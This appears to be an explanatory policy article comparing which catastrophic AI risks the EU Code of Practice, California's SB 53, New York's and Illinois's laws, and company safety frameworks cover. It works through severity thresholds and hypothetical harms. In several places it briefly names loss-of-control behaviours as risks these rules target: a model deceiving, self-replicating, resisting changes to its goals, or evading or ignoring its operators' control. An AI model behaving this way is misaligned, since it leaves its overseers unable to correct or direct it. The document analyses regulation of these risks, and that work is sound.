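# Catastrophic AI Risks Left off the Standard List, and the Case for Including Them

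## What the standard list covers and what it leaves out

Since 2023, governments and AI companies have drawn up rules for the gravest risks that the most capable AI models might pose. The rules differ in legal force and detail, but most name the same few dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, cyberattacks, and loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down an AI model. The European Union adds harmful manipulation. These make up the standard list. Other candidates include a small group using AI to gain lasting control over a state, discrimination on a very large scale, and infrastructure failures not caused by an attack. The rules set weaker requirements for these risks or don't address them at all.

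### The models and the rules

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its day. Lawmakers usually define these models by the amount of computation used to train them. California's law sets the threshold at 10²⁶ arithmetic operations (text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The EU's AI Act presumes that a model carries "systemic risk" above 10²⁵. Such thresholds become outdated quickly. The experts who chaired the drafting of the EU's safety rules cited estimates that hundreds of models would pass the EU threshold within a few years, though they assumed the rules would bind only five to fifteen companies (statement introducing the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*).

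That chapter, the EU Code for short, is part of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of July 2025. Companies sign the Code of Practice voluntarily to show that they comply with the AI Act. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta is not on the list. Companies that don't sign must still meet their duties under the Act and show compliance by other means. Those duties began to apply in August 2025 and became enforceable in August 2026, and the last date in the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* is August 2027. Analysts at CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, suggested that the chapter may also indicate which norms will shape expectations outside Europe.

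California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, requires frontier-model developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to write, publish and follow a document describing how they assess and limit catastrophic risks from their models. Many already had such a document, known as a safety framework. The first appeared in September 2023. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* reports that sixteen companies promised to publish frameworks at the Seoul AI summit of May 2024, and that four more joined later. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, counted twelve companies that had published one, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. A December 2025 copy of METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six signatories without a framework, among them Mistral AI and Zhipu AI.

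### Three lists side by side

Appendix 1.4 of the EU Code names four "specified systemic risks" that every signatory must assess.

- The CBRN item covers both attacks and accidents. It concerns models that make such weapons or materials significantly easier for malicious actors to develop, acquire or use, or that significantly increase the harm they can do.
- Cyber offence means enabling large-scale, sophisticated attacks, for instance by automating the search for software vulnerabilities and the writing of code to exploit them.
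- Loss of control may emerge, in the drafters' account, from misalignment with human intent, deception, self-replication or a model's resistance to changes in its goals.
- Harmful manipulation is the strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour, aimed at large populations or at high-stakes decision-makers, through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting.

SB 53, a Californian law, covers nearly the same risks but defines them differently. Under it, a catastrophic risk must involve an incident that passes a set threshold of casualties or damage and in which a frontier model does one of three things: gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a CBRN weapon; acts without meaningful human oversight in a way that is a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person had done it; or evades the control of its developer or user.

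California's cyber clause is narrower than the EU Code's. If a criminal group directed a model step by step through a large attack on hospital networks, the EU Code would cover the attack because the model made the group more capable. California's definition could exclude it because the group closely supervised the model. The Californian list is wider in that it covers unsupervised extortion and theft, which have no entry of their own in the Code's Appendix 1.4, but it has no entry for manipulation.

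Company frameworks are similar. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that most cover CBRN weapons, cyberattacks and autonomy, while a minority add discrimination at scale or child sexual exploitation. "Autonomy" here means a model's ability to carry out long tasks without supervision, which many loss-of-control scenarios depend on. Some companies cover less. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which scores and compares these policies, gave Meta 25% for its coverage of known risks. Meta's framework covered cybersecurity and chemical and biological risks, but left out nuclear and radiological weapons, persuasion, loss of control and the automation of AI research. The framework contained no justification for this choice of domains.

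| Risk | EU Code | SB 53 | Company frameworks |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN weapons | Specified; includes accidents | Named, where the model gives expert-level help | Most cover it |
| Cyberattacks | Specified | Named, where the model acts without meaningful human oversight | Most cover them |
| Loss of control | Specified | Named, as evading the control of developer or user | Most cover it, as autonomy |
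| Harmful manipulation | Specified | Not mentioned | Not among the areas that most share |
| Large-scale discrimination | Example only | Not mentioned | A minority cover it |
| Child sexual exploitation | Example only, as harmful content | Not mentioned | A minority cover it |

The right-hand column goes out of date fastest, because companies can rewrite their frameworks whenever they like. METR's *Published company policies* shows that Anthropic's policy went from version 3.0 in February 2026 to version 3.4. Anyone who needs to know what a particular company covers will need to read the current version.

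These three lists were not drawn up independently. Appendix 1.4 was drafted with "international approaches" taken into account, as the AI Act required. California's legislators noted in SB 53 that the major developers already published frameworks voluntarily, and they made the practice compulsory. The division of subjects is older than either text. The Bletchley Declaration, which governments issued after the first AI Safety Summit in 2023, associated frontier AI with misuse, problems of control and cybersecurity, and listed human rights, fairness, accountability and privacy among AI's broader impacts. Bengio and colleagues use the same division. They narrowed their 2026 edition to risks that arise at the frontier of capability, dropping the 2025 edition's coverage of bias, privacy, copyright and the environment, but they kept chapters on labour markets and human autonomy.

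Some lists cover more risks, but they don't necessarily count more of them as catastrophic. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), written by a largely Chinese group of institutions with some European members, sorts the risks of civilian AI into five areas: misuse and crime, information integrity, critical systems, social cognition and structure, and catastrophic and existential risk. Its writing group regards the first three as the most pressing because they have already done real damage. The report applies the word "catastrophic" mainly to loss of control over highly autonomous systems, deception, self-replication and the spread of dangerous capabilities. It puts employment and education in a separate area, where effects build up slowly, and recommends sustained monitoring for them.

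### Three forms of omission

A risk may be called "omitted" because a text does not mention it, mentions it only as an example, or covers it only in general wording. The difference matters to anyone who wants to change a list, because it determines what a developer may already have to do.

SB 53 has the clearest omissions. Its definition of catastrophic risk does not list discrimination, mass surveillance or power concentration, and because the list is closed, it excludes any harm it does not name, however severe. The law firm Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) contrasts the law's focus with "more immediate risks such as bias, misinformation, or privacy concerns". That contrast fits only some of what SB 53 leaves out, since a group using AI to take lasting control of a government would hardly be a lesser or more everyday harm than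 a cyberattack.

In the EU Code the most common form is the example. Appendix 1.1 sets out five broad types of risk, which concern safety, public health, public security, people's fundamental rights, and society as a whole. It then gives examples that signatories must draw upon when they compile a list of candidates. The examples are:

- major accidents, and risks to critical sectors or infrastructure
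- risks to public mental health, freedom of expression and information, non-discrimination, and privacy and personal data
- risks to the environment and to non-human welfare
- risks to economic security and democratic processes
- risks from concentration of power
- risks from illegal, violent, hateful, radicalising or false content, including child sexual abuse material and intimate images that people did not consent to share

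A signatory therefore has to consider concentration of power and judge whether it is a systemic risk stemming from its own model. If it concludes that it is not, it does not have to do the detailed work on that risk. Signatories have no such choice about the four risks in Appendix 1.4. MediaLaws' *AI Code of Practice 2nd draft analysis* describes how the second draft of the Code required signatories to treat large-scale illegal discrimination as a systemic risk. The final text mentions discrimination only as an example of a risk to consider.

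Coverage is weakest when a risk falls only under general wording, because someone inside the company has to think of the risk before any duty can follow. Neither appendix names gradual disempowerment, in which people lose influence over the economy, culture and the state step by step as AI replaces their participation. It could still count as a risk "to society as a whole", a phrase broad enough to work as a catch-all clause for severe harms the list does not name. Mass surveillance is in a similar position, although its coverage is stronger because privacy is given as an example.

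### What changes once a risk is on the list

The EU Code shows most fully what difference listing a risk makes, because it sets out what a signatory must do about each risk it has identified. These duties are the same however the risk came to be identified. The four specified risks always count as identified, while any other risk counts only if the company's own assessment identifies it.

The company first writes scenarios for how the harm might happen. It gathers outside information, such as from incident databases and expert interviews, and tests the model with evaluations that are at least state of the art. The evaluations may be question sets, simulated tasks, attempts by specialists to draw out dangerous behaviour, or studies of how much a model improves what people can do. For most risks, the Code treats twenty business days as an appropriate period for this work. The company then estimates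 how likely and how severe the harm is, in words or numbers.

A company also sets acceptance criteria for deciding whether a risk is low enough to proceed. These are usually risk tiers, which must be measurable and defined by what the model can do. At least one must be a tier that the model has not reached. In its framework, the company also forecasts when it expects a model to pass the highest tier that its existing models have reached. The rules are stricter for the four specified risks in Appendix 1.4, which must have tiers. For any other risk, the company may define different criteria if tiers are unsuitable. The company may not proceed with developing, selling or using the model unless it finds the risks acceptable, with a safety margin.

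Outside evaluators with expertise in the particular risk must also test the model, and the company must give them adequate access, time and resources. The company may skip this if the model is no more dangerous than one already assessed, or if it searches early for evaluators, for example through a public call open for twenty business days, and finds nobody qualified. If it finds nobody, it must treat the lack of outside evaluation as an added uncertainty.

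All of this goes into a report to the AI Office, the European Commission body that supervises these models. The company normally submits the report by the time the model reaches the market. The report includes the evaluation results with random samples of the model's inputs and outputs, any available reports from outside evaluators, and a detailed justification for proceeding. The company generally updates it every six months for its most capable models. If the company considered a risk and set it aside, the report must describe how the company identified risks, but it doesn't have to include test results for that one.

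So when two companies release similar models, the AI Office can expect both to submit evaluations of cyber offence. But one may submit a full analysis of concentration of power while the other submits only a few lines about process, and both could still be complying with the Code.

Adding risks to the list also has drawbacks. Each addition to Appendix 1.4 would commit every signatory to this whole sequence and draw on the same small pool of qualified evaluators and officials. In a statement that the Future of Life Institute reproduces, the chairs of the drafting group described the AI Office's staff as exceptional but few, and backed a proposal to enlarge its safety unit to 100 people. A regulator with limited staff has some reason to keep the list at four risks if a longer one would mean examining each risk badly.

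### Deciding what to list

Someone drawing up or judging a list first has to decide how severe a harm must be to count as catastrophic, and whether it must come from a single incident. They then need to search for candidates and ask whether anyone can measure each one well enough to support a meaningful duty. They need to assess the omitted risks one at a time and compare their size with that of the listed ones. They should also check whose preferences shaped the list. Finally, they have to choose whether a risk enters a law or policy as a specified item, as an example or through a general clause.

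## Setting the severity threshold: deaths, damage and single incidents

American state laws define most exactly how severe a harm must be to count as catastrophic. California, New York and Illinois all set the threshold at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must also arise from a single incident, and the AI model must have done one of a few listed things. Summaries often quote the figures without these conditions.

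### SB 53 clause by clause

AGORA reproduces the core of the definition of catastrophic risk in California's SB 53. Because the definition covers risks, a developer must apply it before anything has gone wrong. The risk must be "foreseeable and material", and the statute defines neither word. It can come from developing, storing, using or deploying a frontier model. A company must therefore consider models it has built but not released, since its staff may already be using them and thieves may copy them from its servers.

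The developer's activity must "materially contribute" to the harm but need not be its main cause. If a terrorist releases a nerve agent that a model helped to make, the terrorist is the main cause, but the developer may still have contributed materially. The first version of New York's RAISE Act required a stronger causal link. According to *California's SB 53*, a Future of Privacy Forum explainer on the Californian law, the harm had to be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities, and the developer's actions had to be a "substantial factor" in it.

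"More than 50 people" means at least 51. On the natural reading, deaths and serious injuries count together, so 20 dead and 31 seriously injured would be enough. Property may be tangible or intangible, but a separate section excludes losses in the value of equity. If an attack on a bank destroys $400 million worth of records and equipment, and the bank's shares then lose $3 billion in value, only the $400 million counts, so the attack falls short of the threshold.

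The harm must arise from "a single incident", another term the statute leaves undefined. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), a legislative staff analysis from September 2025, applies the phrase to deaths and injuries as well as property damage. On a quick reading, the phrase could apply only to property damage, which comes just before it in the sentence.

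That incident must also involve conduct on SB 53's list: expert-level help with a CBRN weapon, evasion of control, or an unsupervised cyberattack or crime. The only crimes that count are murder, assault, extortion and theft. The omission of manslaughter matters a good deal for accidents.

The law then excludes three kinds of risk. A developer doesn't have to count the risk from information that people could find in much the same form outside a foundation model (a broadly trained, general-purpose AI model), as when a model only repeats what is in a chemistry textbook. A developer also doesn't have to count harm from a model combined with other software if the model didn't materially contribute to the harm. This second exclusion adds little, because the main definition already requires a material contribution.

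The remaining exclusion, which is more politically significant, covers "lawful activity of the federal government". If a federal agency lawfully uses a model in an operation that kills hundreds of people, the risk of those deaths is not a catastrophic risk under SB 53. The exclusion doesn't cover Californian agencies, foreign governments, companies or unlawful federal activity. But a federal government strongly influences what federal law permits, so the requirement that the activity be lawful is weakest as a safeguard when that government is itself the danger.

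Some parts of SB 53 apply below the 50-person threshold. Developers must report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services, including any loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury. The whistleblower provisions repeat the definition of catastrophic risk but apply it to foundation models in general. A safety employee who warns of a catastrophic risk from one of the developer's smaller models may therefore have legal protection, even though the developer's published framework only has to cover its frontier models.

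### Thresholds with and without a list

California's previous attempt, SB 1047, would have covered more. The same committee's *SB 1047* (2024) gives the definition of "critical harm" as of June 2024, some months before Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill. Critical harm included mass casualties from a CBRN weapon. It also included mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage, either from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure or from a model autonomously doing something that would be a serious or violent felony. A final catch-all clause covered "other grave harms to public safety and security" of comparable severity.

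SB 53 had no such clause even in draft. The July 2025 version, described in the committee's earlier *SB 53* analysis (2025), set the casualty threshold at more than 100 people. By September the figure had dropped to 50, which would have widened the law on its own, but the other changes narrowed it. "Single incident, scheme, or course of conduct" became "single incident". The July draft covered a model that could "conduct or assist in" a cyberattack, while the final law covers only attacks the model carries out with no meaningful supervision. "Damage to rights in money or property" became damage to, or loss of, property.

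New York made a similar change. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments (S 8828)* (2026). The original also used the term "critical harm", which meant 100 or more deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in property damage or monetary loss, according to the *Guide to the RAISE Act*. The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, replaced this with California's definition, including the exclusions and the rule on equity. Illinois also adopted California's definition in SB 315, which was signed on July 6, 2026, according to Capitol News Illinois (2026). The enacted text, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, matches California's on every point discussed here.

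| Text | People dead or seriously injured | Damage | Incident test | Severe harms outside the list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, June 2024 version | "Mass casualties", with no number | At least $500 million | One or several related incidents, for cyberattacks | Covered, if they threaten public safety and security and are of comparable severity |
| SB 53, July 2025 draft | More than 100 | More than $1 billion | Single incident, scheme or course of conduct | Not covered |
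| SB 53, as enacted | More than 50 | More than $1 billion | Single incident | Not covered |
| RAISE Act, as amended | More than 50 | More than $1 billion | Single incident | Not covered |
| Illinois SB 315 | More than 50 | More than $1 billion | Single incident | Not covered |

None of these texts covers an incident based on deaths or dollar damage alone. SB 1047 came closest, but its catch-all covered only harms to public safety and security that were comparable to the listed ones. The three enacted laws have closed lists, and their numerical thresholds only determine which cases of the listed conduct are serious enough to count.

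Several published summaries misstate this test. The Future of Privacy Forum lists four alternatives: a risk that a model could contribute to 50 or more deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage, help with a CBRN weapon, commit crimes unsupervised, or evade control. On that reading, the law would cover any sufficiently deadly accident, as well as a model that briefly evaded control and hurt nobody, but it covers neither. The Assembly committee's synopsis of the September bill shortens the test to "more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage", omitting serious injuries, the single-incident requirement and the list.

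Other summaries include the list but change its contents. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) explains the structure correctly but adds fraud to the crimes, although the closest the statute comes is theft by false pretense. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, from the law firm Wiley, leaves out extortion and limits evasion of control to cases that show "materially increased catastrophic risk", a condition that the statute attaches to a different provision, on reporting deceptive behaviour by models. The *Guide to the RAISE Act* describes weapons and crimes as things that New York's original critical harm "may include", as though they were examples. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes the original definition as tied to those categories of conduct, as the current one is. Because the summaries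 differ, the statutes are a more reliable source for comparing lists.

### Four invented cases

Four hypothetical cases show how the parts of SB 53 work together. In each, a frontier model contributes materially to the harm, and its developer could have foreseen the risk.

Suppose a model gives a small group expert-level help in making a chemical agent, and the group kills 51 people with it in one attack. SB 53 covers this. It would not cover the attack if exactly 50 people died and nobody else was seriously injured, though a real chemical attack on that scale would probably injure many more. The developer's best argument would be that the group could have found the same information elsewhere, but this would not hold if the model had done more than repeat published material, for instance by working out why the group's first attempts had failed.

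A model that controls part of an electricity grid could misjudge demand on a very cold night and cut off a city, killing 80 people. The death toll is high enough and there is plainly a single incident, but the risk falls outside the definition because the model did none of the listed things. It didn't help with a weapon, attack a computer system or evade anyone's control. A human controller who made the same honest mistake might be charged with manslaughter, but the mistake wouldn't be murder or assault. If the model had ignored an operator's command to restore the power, the definition might have covered the same 80 deaths, as evasion of control.

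The developer might still have to report the deaths to the state. The reporting duty covers "loss of control" that kills anyone, and the statute doesn't define that phrase, so a lawyer could argue that the operators had lost control of a model they couldn't correct in time. But a duty to report the accident afterward wouldn't oblige the developer to assess the danger before releasing the model.

In a hypothetical case, 300 hospitals use software, built on a frontier model, that ranks emergency patients by urgency. It underrates certain symptoms, causing 400 deaths in a year. That is almost eight times the minimum that counts, but it averages about 1.3 deaths per hospital, so many hospitals might notice nothing unusual. The developer would call these hundreds of separate incidents. California's attorney general could answer that one faulty update caused them all, an argument that the July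 draft's phrase "course of conduct" would have made easier. Winning that argument still wouldn't be enough, because triage mistakes aren't on the list of conduct.

**Wrongful refusals that cost $1.2 billion.** A state agency uses a model to decide benefit claims, and the model wrongly refuses 200,000 households an average of $6,000 each. The $1.2 billion total is above the threshold, but it is debatable whether money a household should have received is lost property. The July draft's "rights in money or property" would have fitted better. The refusals also happen one household at a time, and a mistaken refusal is not theft or extortion. The federal exclusion wouldn't apply to a state agency, and even a federal agency could rely on it only if its refusals were lawful.

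The list of conduct excludes all of the last three cases. Lowering the threshold to ten deaths or $100 million wouldn't cover any of them, and neither would replacing "single incident" with "course of conduct". Covering such harms requires changing the list or adding a catch-all clause. The catch-all in the June 2024 version of SB 1047 would probably have covered the grid failure, since 80 deaths in a night is a grave harm to public safety. It might also have covered the triage deaths, because it didn't mention a single incident. The benefit refusals would have been much harder to describe as a matter of public safety and security.

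### The reasons for numbers and closed lists

A company deciding what to test needs to know what the law expects of it. A numerical threshold and a closed list help with that, and California's legislators clearly valued this kind of certainty. When they told officials how to review SB 53's definitions of covered models and companies, they asked for simple definitions that companies can apply before training begins and that outsiders can verify.

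However, a threshold of 50 deaths is exact only after the event, when somebody has counted the victims. Nobody can forecast whether an attack would kill 49 people or 51, so before the event the threshold can only mean something like "dozens of people, not two or three".

Clear definitions also make a breach easier to prove. SB 53 bars developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, but exempts statements made reasonably and in good faith. If a company publicly denied that its model posed any catastrophic risk and the attorney general disagreed, under the present definition they would argue about whether the model could help someone make a weapon that kills more than 50 people, and tests can provide evidence on that question. If the definition also included "other grave harms", the company could reply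 that it had honestly interpreted the phrase differently, and the exemption might protect it.

The list has a separate justification. The Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, an expert group Newsom set up after his veto, advised legislators to focus on marginal risk, the danger that AI models add to what society already accepts from older technology such as search engines. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection defended SB 53's definition on this basis, arguing that each kind of listed conduct used to require expert knowledge and that a frontier model can now supply the knowledge or act by itself. For example, a search engine may point someone to information about deadly pathogens, but a model can put the information together and guide the person through making one.

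This is a good argument for listing weapons and cyberattacks. It justifies the rest of the list less well, since assault and theft have never required much expertise. It also doesn't explain why the list omits errors. A model can repeat a misjudgement in 300 hospitals on the same day, whereas a tired doctor's is confined to one, so this is also a danger that older technology posed to a lesser degree. The committee warned of a similar risk in its analysis, where it said that widespread reliance on a few models could expose healthcare and finance to systemic failures, but the definition it later defended excludes such failures.

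The precision a definition needs also depends on the duties attached to it. SB 1047 would have prohibited the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. In its June 2024 version, a first violation could cost a developer 10% of what it had spent on the model, excluding labour. For models with at least $100 million in computing costs, that could mean $10 million or more. A company facing that penalty could reasonably object to a phrase like "comparable severity". SB 53 mostly requires companies to publish documents, report incidents and follow their own frameworks, so misreading a broad definition would have milder consequences. The argument for a closed list is therefore weaker for SB 53 than for SB 1047, even though SB 1047 was the bill with the catch-all.

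A wider definition can also make a law less strict. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), a separate bill introduced in February, would shield developers from liability for "critical harms" that they didn't cause intentionally or recklessly, provided they publish certain safety documents. Under such a law, adding a harm to the definition might leave its victims unable to sue.

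### Objections to the threshold

Under the single-incident test, 51 deaths in a subway station can count, while 400 deaths spread across 300 emergency rooms don't, even though more people have died. Newsom raised a related objection when he vetoed SB 1047, writing that the bill took no account of whether a system "is deployed in high-risk environments" or makes critical decisions. The definition of catastrophic risk in SB 53, which he signed, also leaves out these factors. A model that runs a power grid, ranks patients or decides benefit claims is working in a high-risk environment, but its mistakes there fall outside that definition.

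A practical argument for the test is that investigators can usually tell who died from a chemical attack. Emergency patients are already ill, so to find the 400 deaths someone would have to compare death rates with and without the software, adjust for differences between hospitals, and defend the estimate in court. A law can require that work, and public health agencies do it routinely for drugs and pollution. But the estimate would have a margin of error, which makes a sharp threshold awkward to apply. A drafter who wanted to include diffuse harm might do better to count deaths from a common cause over a fixed period, such as a year, and specify the standard of evidence required.

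If a small group used AI to take lasting control of a state government without killing anyone or destroying property, the harm would count as zero on both of SB 53's scales, however low the thresholds were set. Money can often be repaid, but citizens who lose the means of removing their rulers may not get it back. A threshold for political harm would therefore need a different test, such as whether people could still reverse the outcome through courts and elections. Officials would have to make contested political judgements to apply it, possibly under pressure from the people they were judging. That is a serious drawback, but it is a stronger argument against leaving the judgement to a single agency than against having a threshold.

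The figures are also arbitrary. When the casualty threshold in SB 53 fell from 100 to 50 and the damage threshold stayed at $1 billion, the amount of damage equivalent to one death or serious injury under the law doubled from $10 million to $20 million. The committee's September analysis lists thirteen ways legislators had narrowed the bill but omits the lower casualty threshold, which broadened it. Still, any numerical limit is arbitrary at the edge, and legislators set speed limits and drinking ages anyway. This is the least damaging of the objections because moving the figures would change the outcome of few cases.

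### The yearly review from 2027

SB 53 requires regular review of which models and companies it covers, but not of its severity threshold. By January 1, 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". The definition of "catastrophic risk" is not part of this review, so the department has no duty to consider whether 50 deaths is the right number or whether the list of conduct is complete. The Legislature would have to adopt any change the department recommends. An earlier draft would have let the attorney general redefine by regulation which developers the law covers, but legislators removed that power.

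The other two states left more room to change the definition. From 2028, New York's new oversight office must publish a yearly report that includes any recommended updates to the whole article of law, and the Illinois Emergency Management Agency must do the same for its Act by January 2029. Either could propose a wider definition of catastrophic risk. IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)* notes that the New York office may also adopt rules to implement the law, though it is not clear that this power extends to changing the definition.

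These officials may not see evidence of what is missing. California's Office of Emergency Services will also publish a yearly summary from 2027, but it will cover only critical safety incidents. The triage deaths and the benefit refusals would not qualify, however many occurred. New York and Illinois let their agencies add any other information they consider relevant to the safety of frontier models, so an official there who looked for such harms could include them in the report.

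## Finding candidate risks: open-ended identification or a fixed list

After a drafter decides how severe a harm must be, someone has to find the harms that could be that severe. They can start from a list that experts have agreed on, or examine a particular system and ask what could go wrong with it. Safety engineers call this search hazard identification, and they do it before estimating how likely or severe any harm is.

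### How other industries search for hazards

ISO 31000, the general international standard on risk management, places identification after planning and before analysis. It supplies a process rather than a list of risks. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) examines how well such established methods suit the most capable AI models. ISO 31000 defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives. A company could satisfy that definition by listing threats to its own business, so Ziosi and colleagues give priority to ISO/IEC Guide 51, a safety guide that defines risk by the probability and severity of harm to people. Companies commonly record the risks they find in a risk register. Ziosi and colleagues want the register to include the assumptions, the search method and every later change, which would let an auditor trace why a risk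 was added or dropped.

A hazard and operability study, or HAZOP, starts from what each part of a system is meant to do. A team takes one feature at a time, such as the flow of coolant through a pipe, and uses guidewords such as "no", "more" and "less" to list possible deviations. For each deviation, they ask what could cause it, what would follow and what already guards against it. The guidewords make the team consider failures that none of its members has seen.

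Accidents can also happen when every part works as designed. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, developed system-theoretic process analysis (STPA) to find these as well. Analysts name the losses they want to prevent and the conditions that could lead to them. They then diagram who or what controls each part of the system, the commands each controller gives, and the feedback it receives. For each command, they ask whether harm could follow if the controller gives it, fails to give it, gives it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or applies it for too long or too briefly. Finally, they work out why a controller might do this, for instance because its information is out of date.

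In the EU, the Seveso III Directive of 2012 makes this kind of search a legal duty for sites that hold large quantities of dangerous substances. The directive's fixed list of substances and quantities determines which sites the law covers. Operators of the sites with the largest quantities must work out for themselves how a major accident could happen there. They must consider a possible tank explosion, for example, even if the directive doesn't mention that type of tank. They describe the scenarios in a safety report, which a public authority examines. The authority must stop a site from operating if its precautions are seriously deficient.

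Risks are harder to find in frontier models than in chemical plants. A HAZOP team knows what "less flow" means because an engineer has specified the right flow, but nobody has specified a single right use for a general-purpose model. Ziosi and colleagues argue that methods designed for bounded, predictable systems work less well on these models. They also caution against relying on AI incident databases, because many depend on voluntary reports and may favour incidents that attract publicity. They cite one adapted method, by Wisakanto and colleagues, that starts from a model's capabilities, its knowledge and what its surroundings allow it to do, then traces possible routes to harm.

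### Measure 2.1 step by step

The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* combines a fixed list with an open search. Measure 2.1 of its safety chapter requires every signatory to add the four specified risks in Appendix 1.4 to whatever risks it finds through its own three-step search.

1. The company compiles a list of risks that could come from its model and could be systemic, based on the broad types and examples in Appendix 1.1. It must take into account general research, information about its own and similar models, and serious incidents and near misses. It must also consider relevant information from the AI Office, the Office's scientific panel and other bodies that the Office has endorsed for this purpose.
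2. The company analyses the nature and sources of each candidate. Appendix 1.3 offers 37 possible sources, including a model's ability to plan far ahead, its unreliability, its number of users and its use for tasks it can't do well.
3. The company decides which candidates are systemic risks stemming from the model.

The first step gives the AI Office some influence without amending the Code. If the Office published a warning about, say, hospitals' dependence on a single model, every signatory would have to consider the warning when compiling its list. Each company would still decide for itself whether the risk was systemic.

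The second step involves a wider search than most companies' own policies describe. Ziosi and colleagues found that many safety frameworks focus on what a model can do and how it tends to behave, and give less systematic attention to the setting in which people use it. Appendix 1.3 covers all three. But its wording is fairly loose, because it lists possible sources of risk without requiring a HAZOP, an STPA or any other particular method. Two companies could both follow a "structured process" and put very different amounts of effort into the search.

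### How the capability test removes a candidate

A company can find a severe risk in the first step and properly drop it in the third if the risk does not meet the AI Act's definition of a systemic risk. Under the capability test, the risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models" (Article 3(65)), meaning capabilities that match or exceed those shown by the most advanced models (Article 3(64)). The risk must also have a significant impact on the EU market that can spread at scale through the companies and products that rely on the model.

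Appendix 1.2 calls these three conditions "essential characteristics". It adds six "contributing" ones, which a company considers, though none is required: the risk grows with the model's capability, grows with its reach, develops quickly, sets off other risks, is hard to reverse, or lets a few people do disproportionate harm.

Suppose a company lists the risk that people will use its model to flood health forums with false medical advice, which could cause serious and widespread harm. The company then finds that small, free models write equally convincing advice, concludes that the risk isn't specific to the most advanced models, and removes it from the list. The potential harm is as large as before, yet the more models there are that can cause it, the easier the risk is to remove. A company could even drop a risk over time, as cheaper models gain abilities that only frontier models once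 had.

The test does have a sensible purpose. These duties bind only the developers of the most advanced models, and making them guard against something anyone can do with a free model might burden them heavily while preventing little harm. This argument works best for deliberate misuse, because a person refused by one model can turn to another. It works less well for accidents. An advanced model's mistake could harm hospital patients who would not otherwise have been harmed, even if a weaker model would have made the same mistake, because the hospital might never have trusted the weaker model.

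Which risks qualify depends largely on what "specific to" means. On a strict reading, only the most advanced models can pose the risk. Appendix 1.2 gives this reading some support because it treats a risk's growth with capability as a contributing characteristic, which suggests that the essential characteristic requires more. On a looser reading, the risk need only arise from advanced capabilities, even if weaker models pose a lesser version of it. Appendix 1.3 supports the looser reading, since the sources of risk it names include discriminatory bias and a tendency to make things up, which are not confined to the newest models. The Code's introductory clauses also mention the precautionary principle, particularly for risks that science can't yet assess fully. A company that wants a short list can still make a reasonable case for the strict reading.

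Companies don't apply this test to the four specified risks, because the drafters made that judgement for everyone. Harmful manipulation might have had trouble passing the strict version, since older models can also write tailored propaganda. The test, which civil society groups have objected to, therefore applies only to candidate risks that a company identifies itself.

### How far developers say they will search

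The most detailed evidence about developers comes from *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. In December 2025, researchers at SaferAI scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. One researcher gave the initial scores for risk identification, and two others reviewed them. A score of 0% means that the framework doesn't mention a practice, 10% that it barely acknowledges it, and 100% that it meets the highest standard.

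The median score for risk identification was 16%, and the highest was OpenAI's 32%. The table shows the four measures most relevant to finding risks.

| Company | Covers the main known risks | Justifies what it excludes | Searches for unknown risks before release | Monitors for new risks after release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 50% | 25% | 0% | 5% |
| OpenAI | 75% | 50% | 0% | 10% |
| G42 | 25% | 25% | 7% | 25% |
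| Meta | 25% | 10% | 0% | 63% |
| Google DeepMind | 75% | 10% | 0% | 10% |
| Microsoft | 25% | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| Amazon | 25% | 0% | 10% | 5% |
| xAI | 50% | 0% | 0% | 5% |
| NVIDIA | 25% | 10% | 7% | 5% |
| Magic | 50% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Naver | 25% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Cohere | 10% | 10% | 0% | 25% |

A framework gets full marks on unknown risks only if it commits the company to looking for them before release, with both its own staff and outsiders, and explains what time, access and expertise the searchers will have. Nine companies scored zero. Amazon and G42 earned a little credit for suggesting that adversarial testing may turn up new risks, and NVIDIA for saying that it may test for "emerging risks". Meta did much better on monitoring after release, when the public is already using the model.

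In an early version of its framework, OpenAI set up a dedicated team effort to identify and add new categories of risk, and acknowledged that its existing categories were "almost certainly not exhaustive". The later version that SaferAI scored contains no such commitment.

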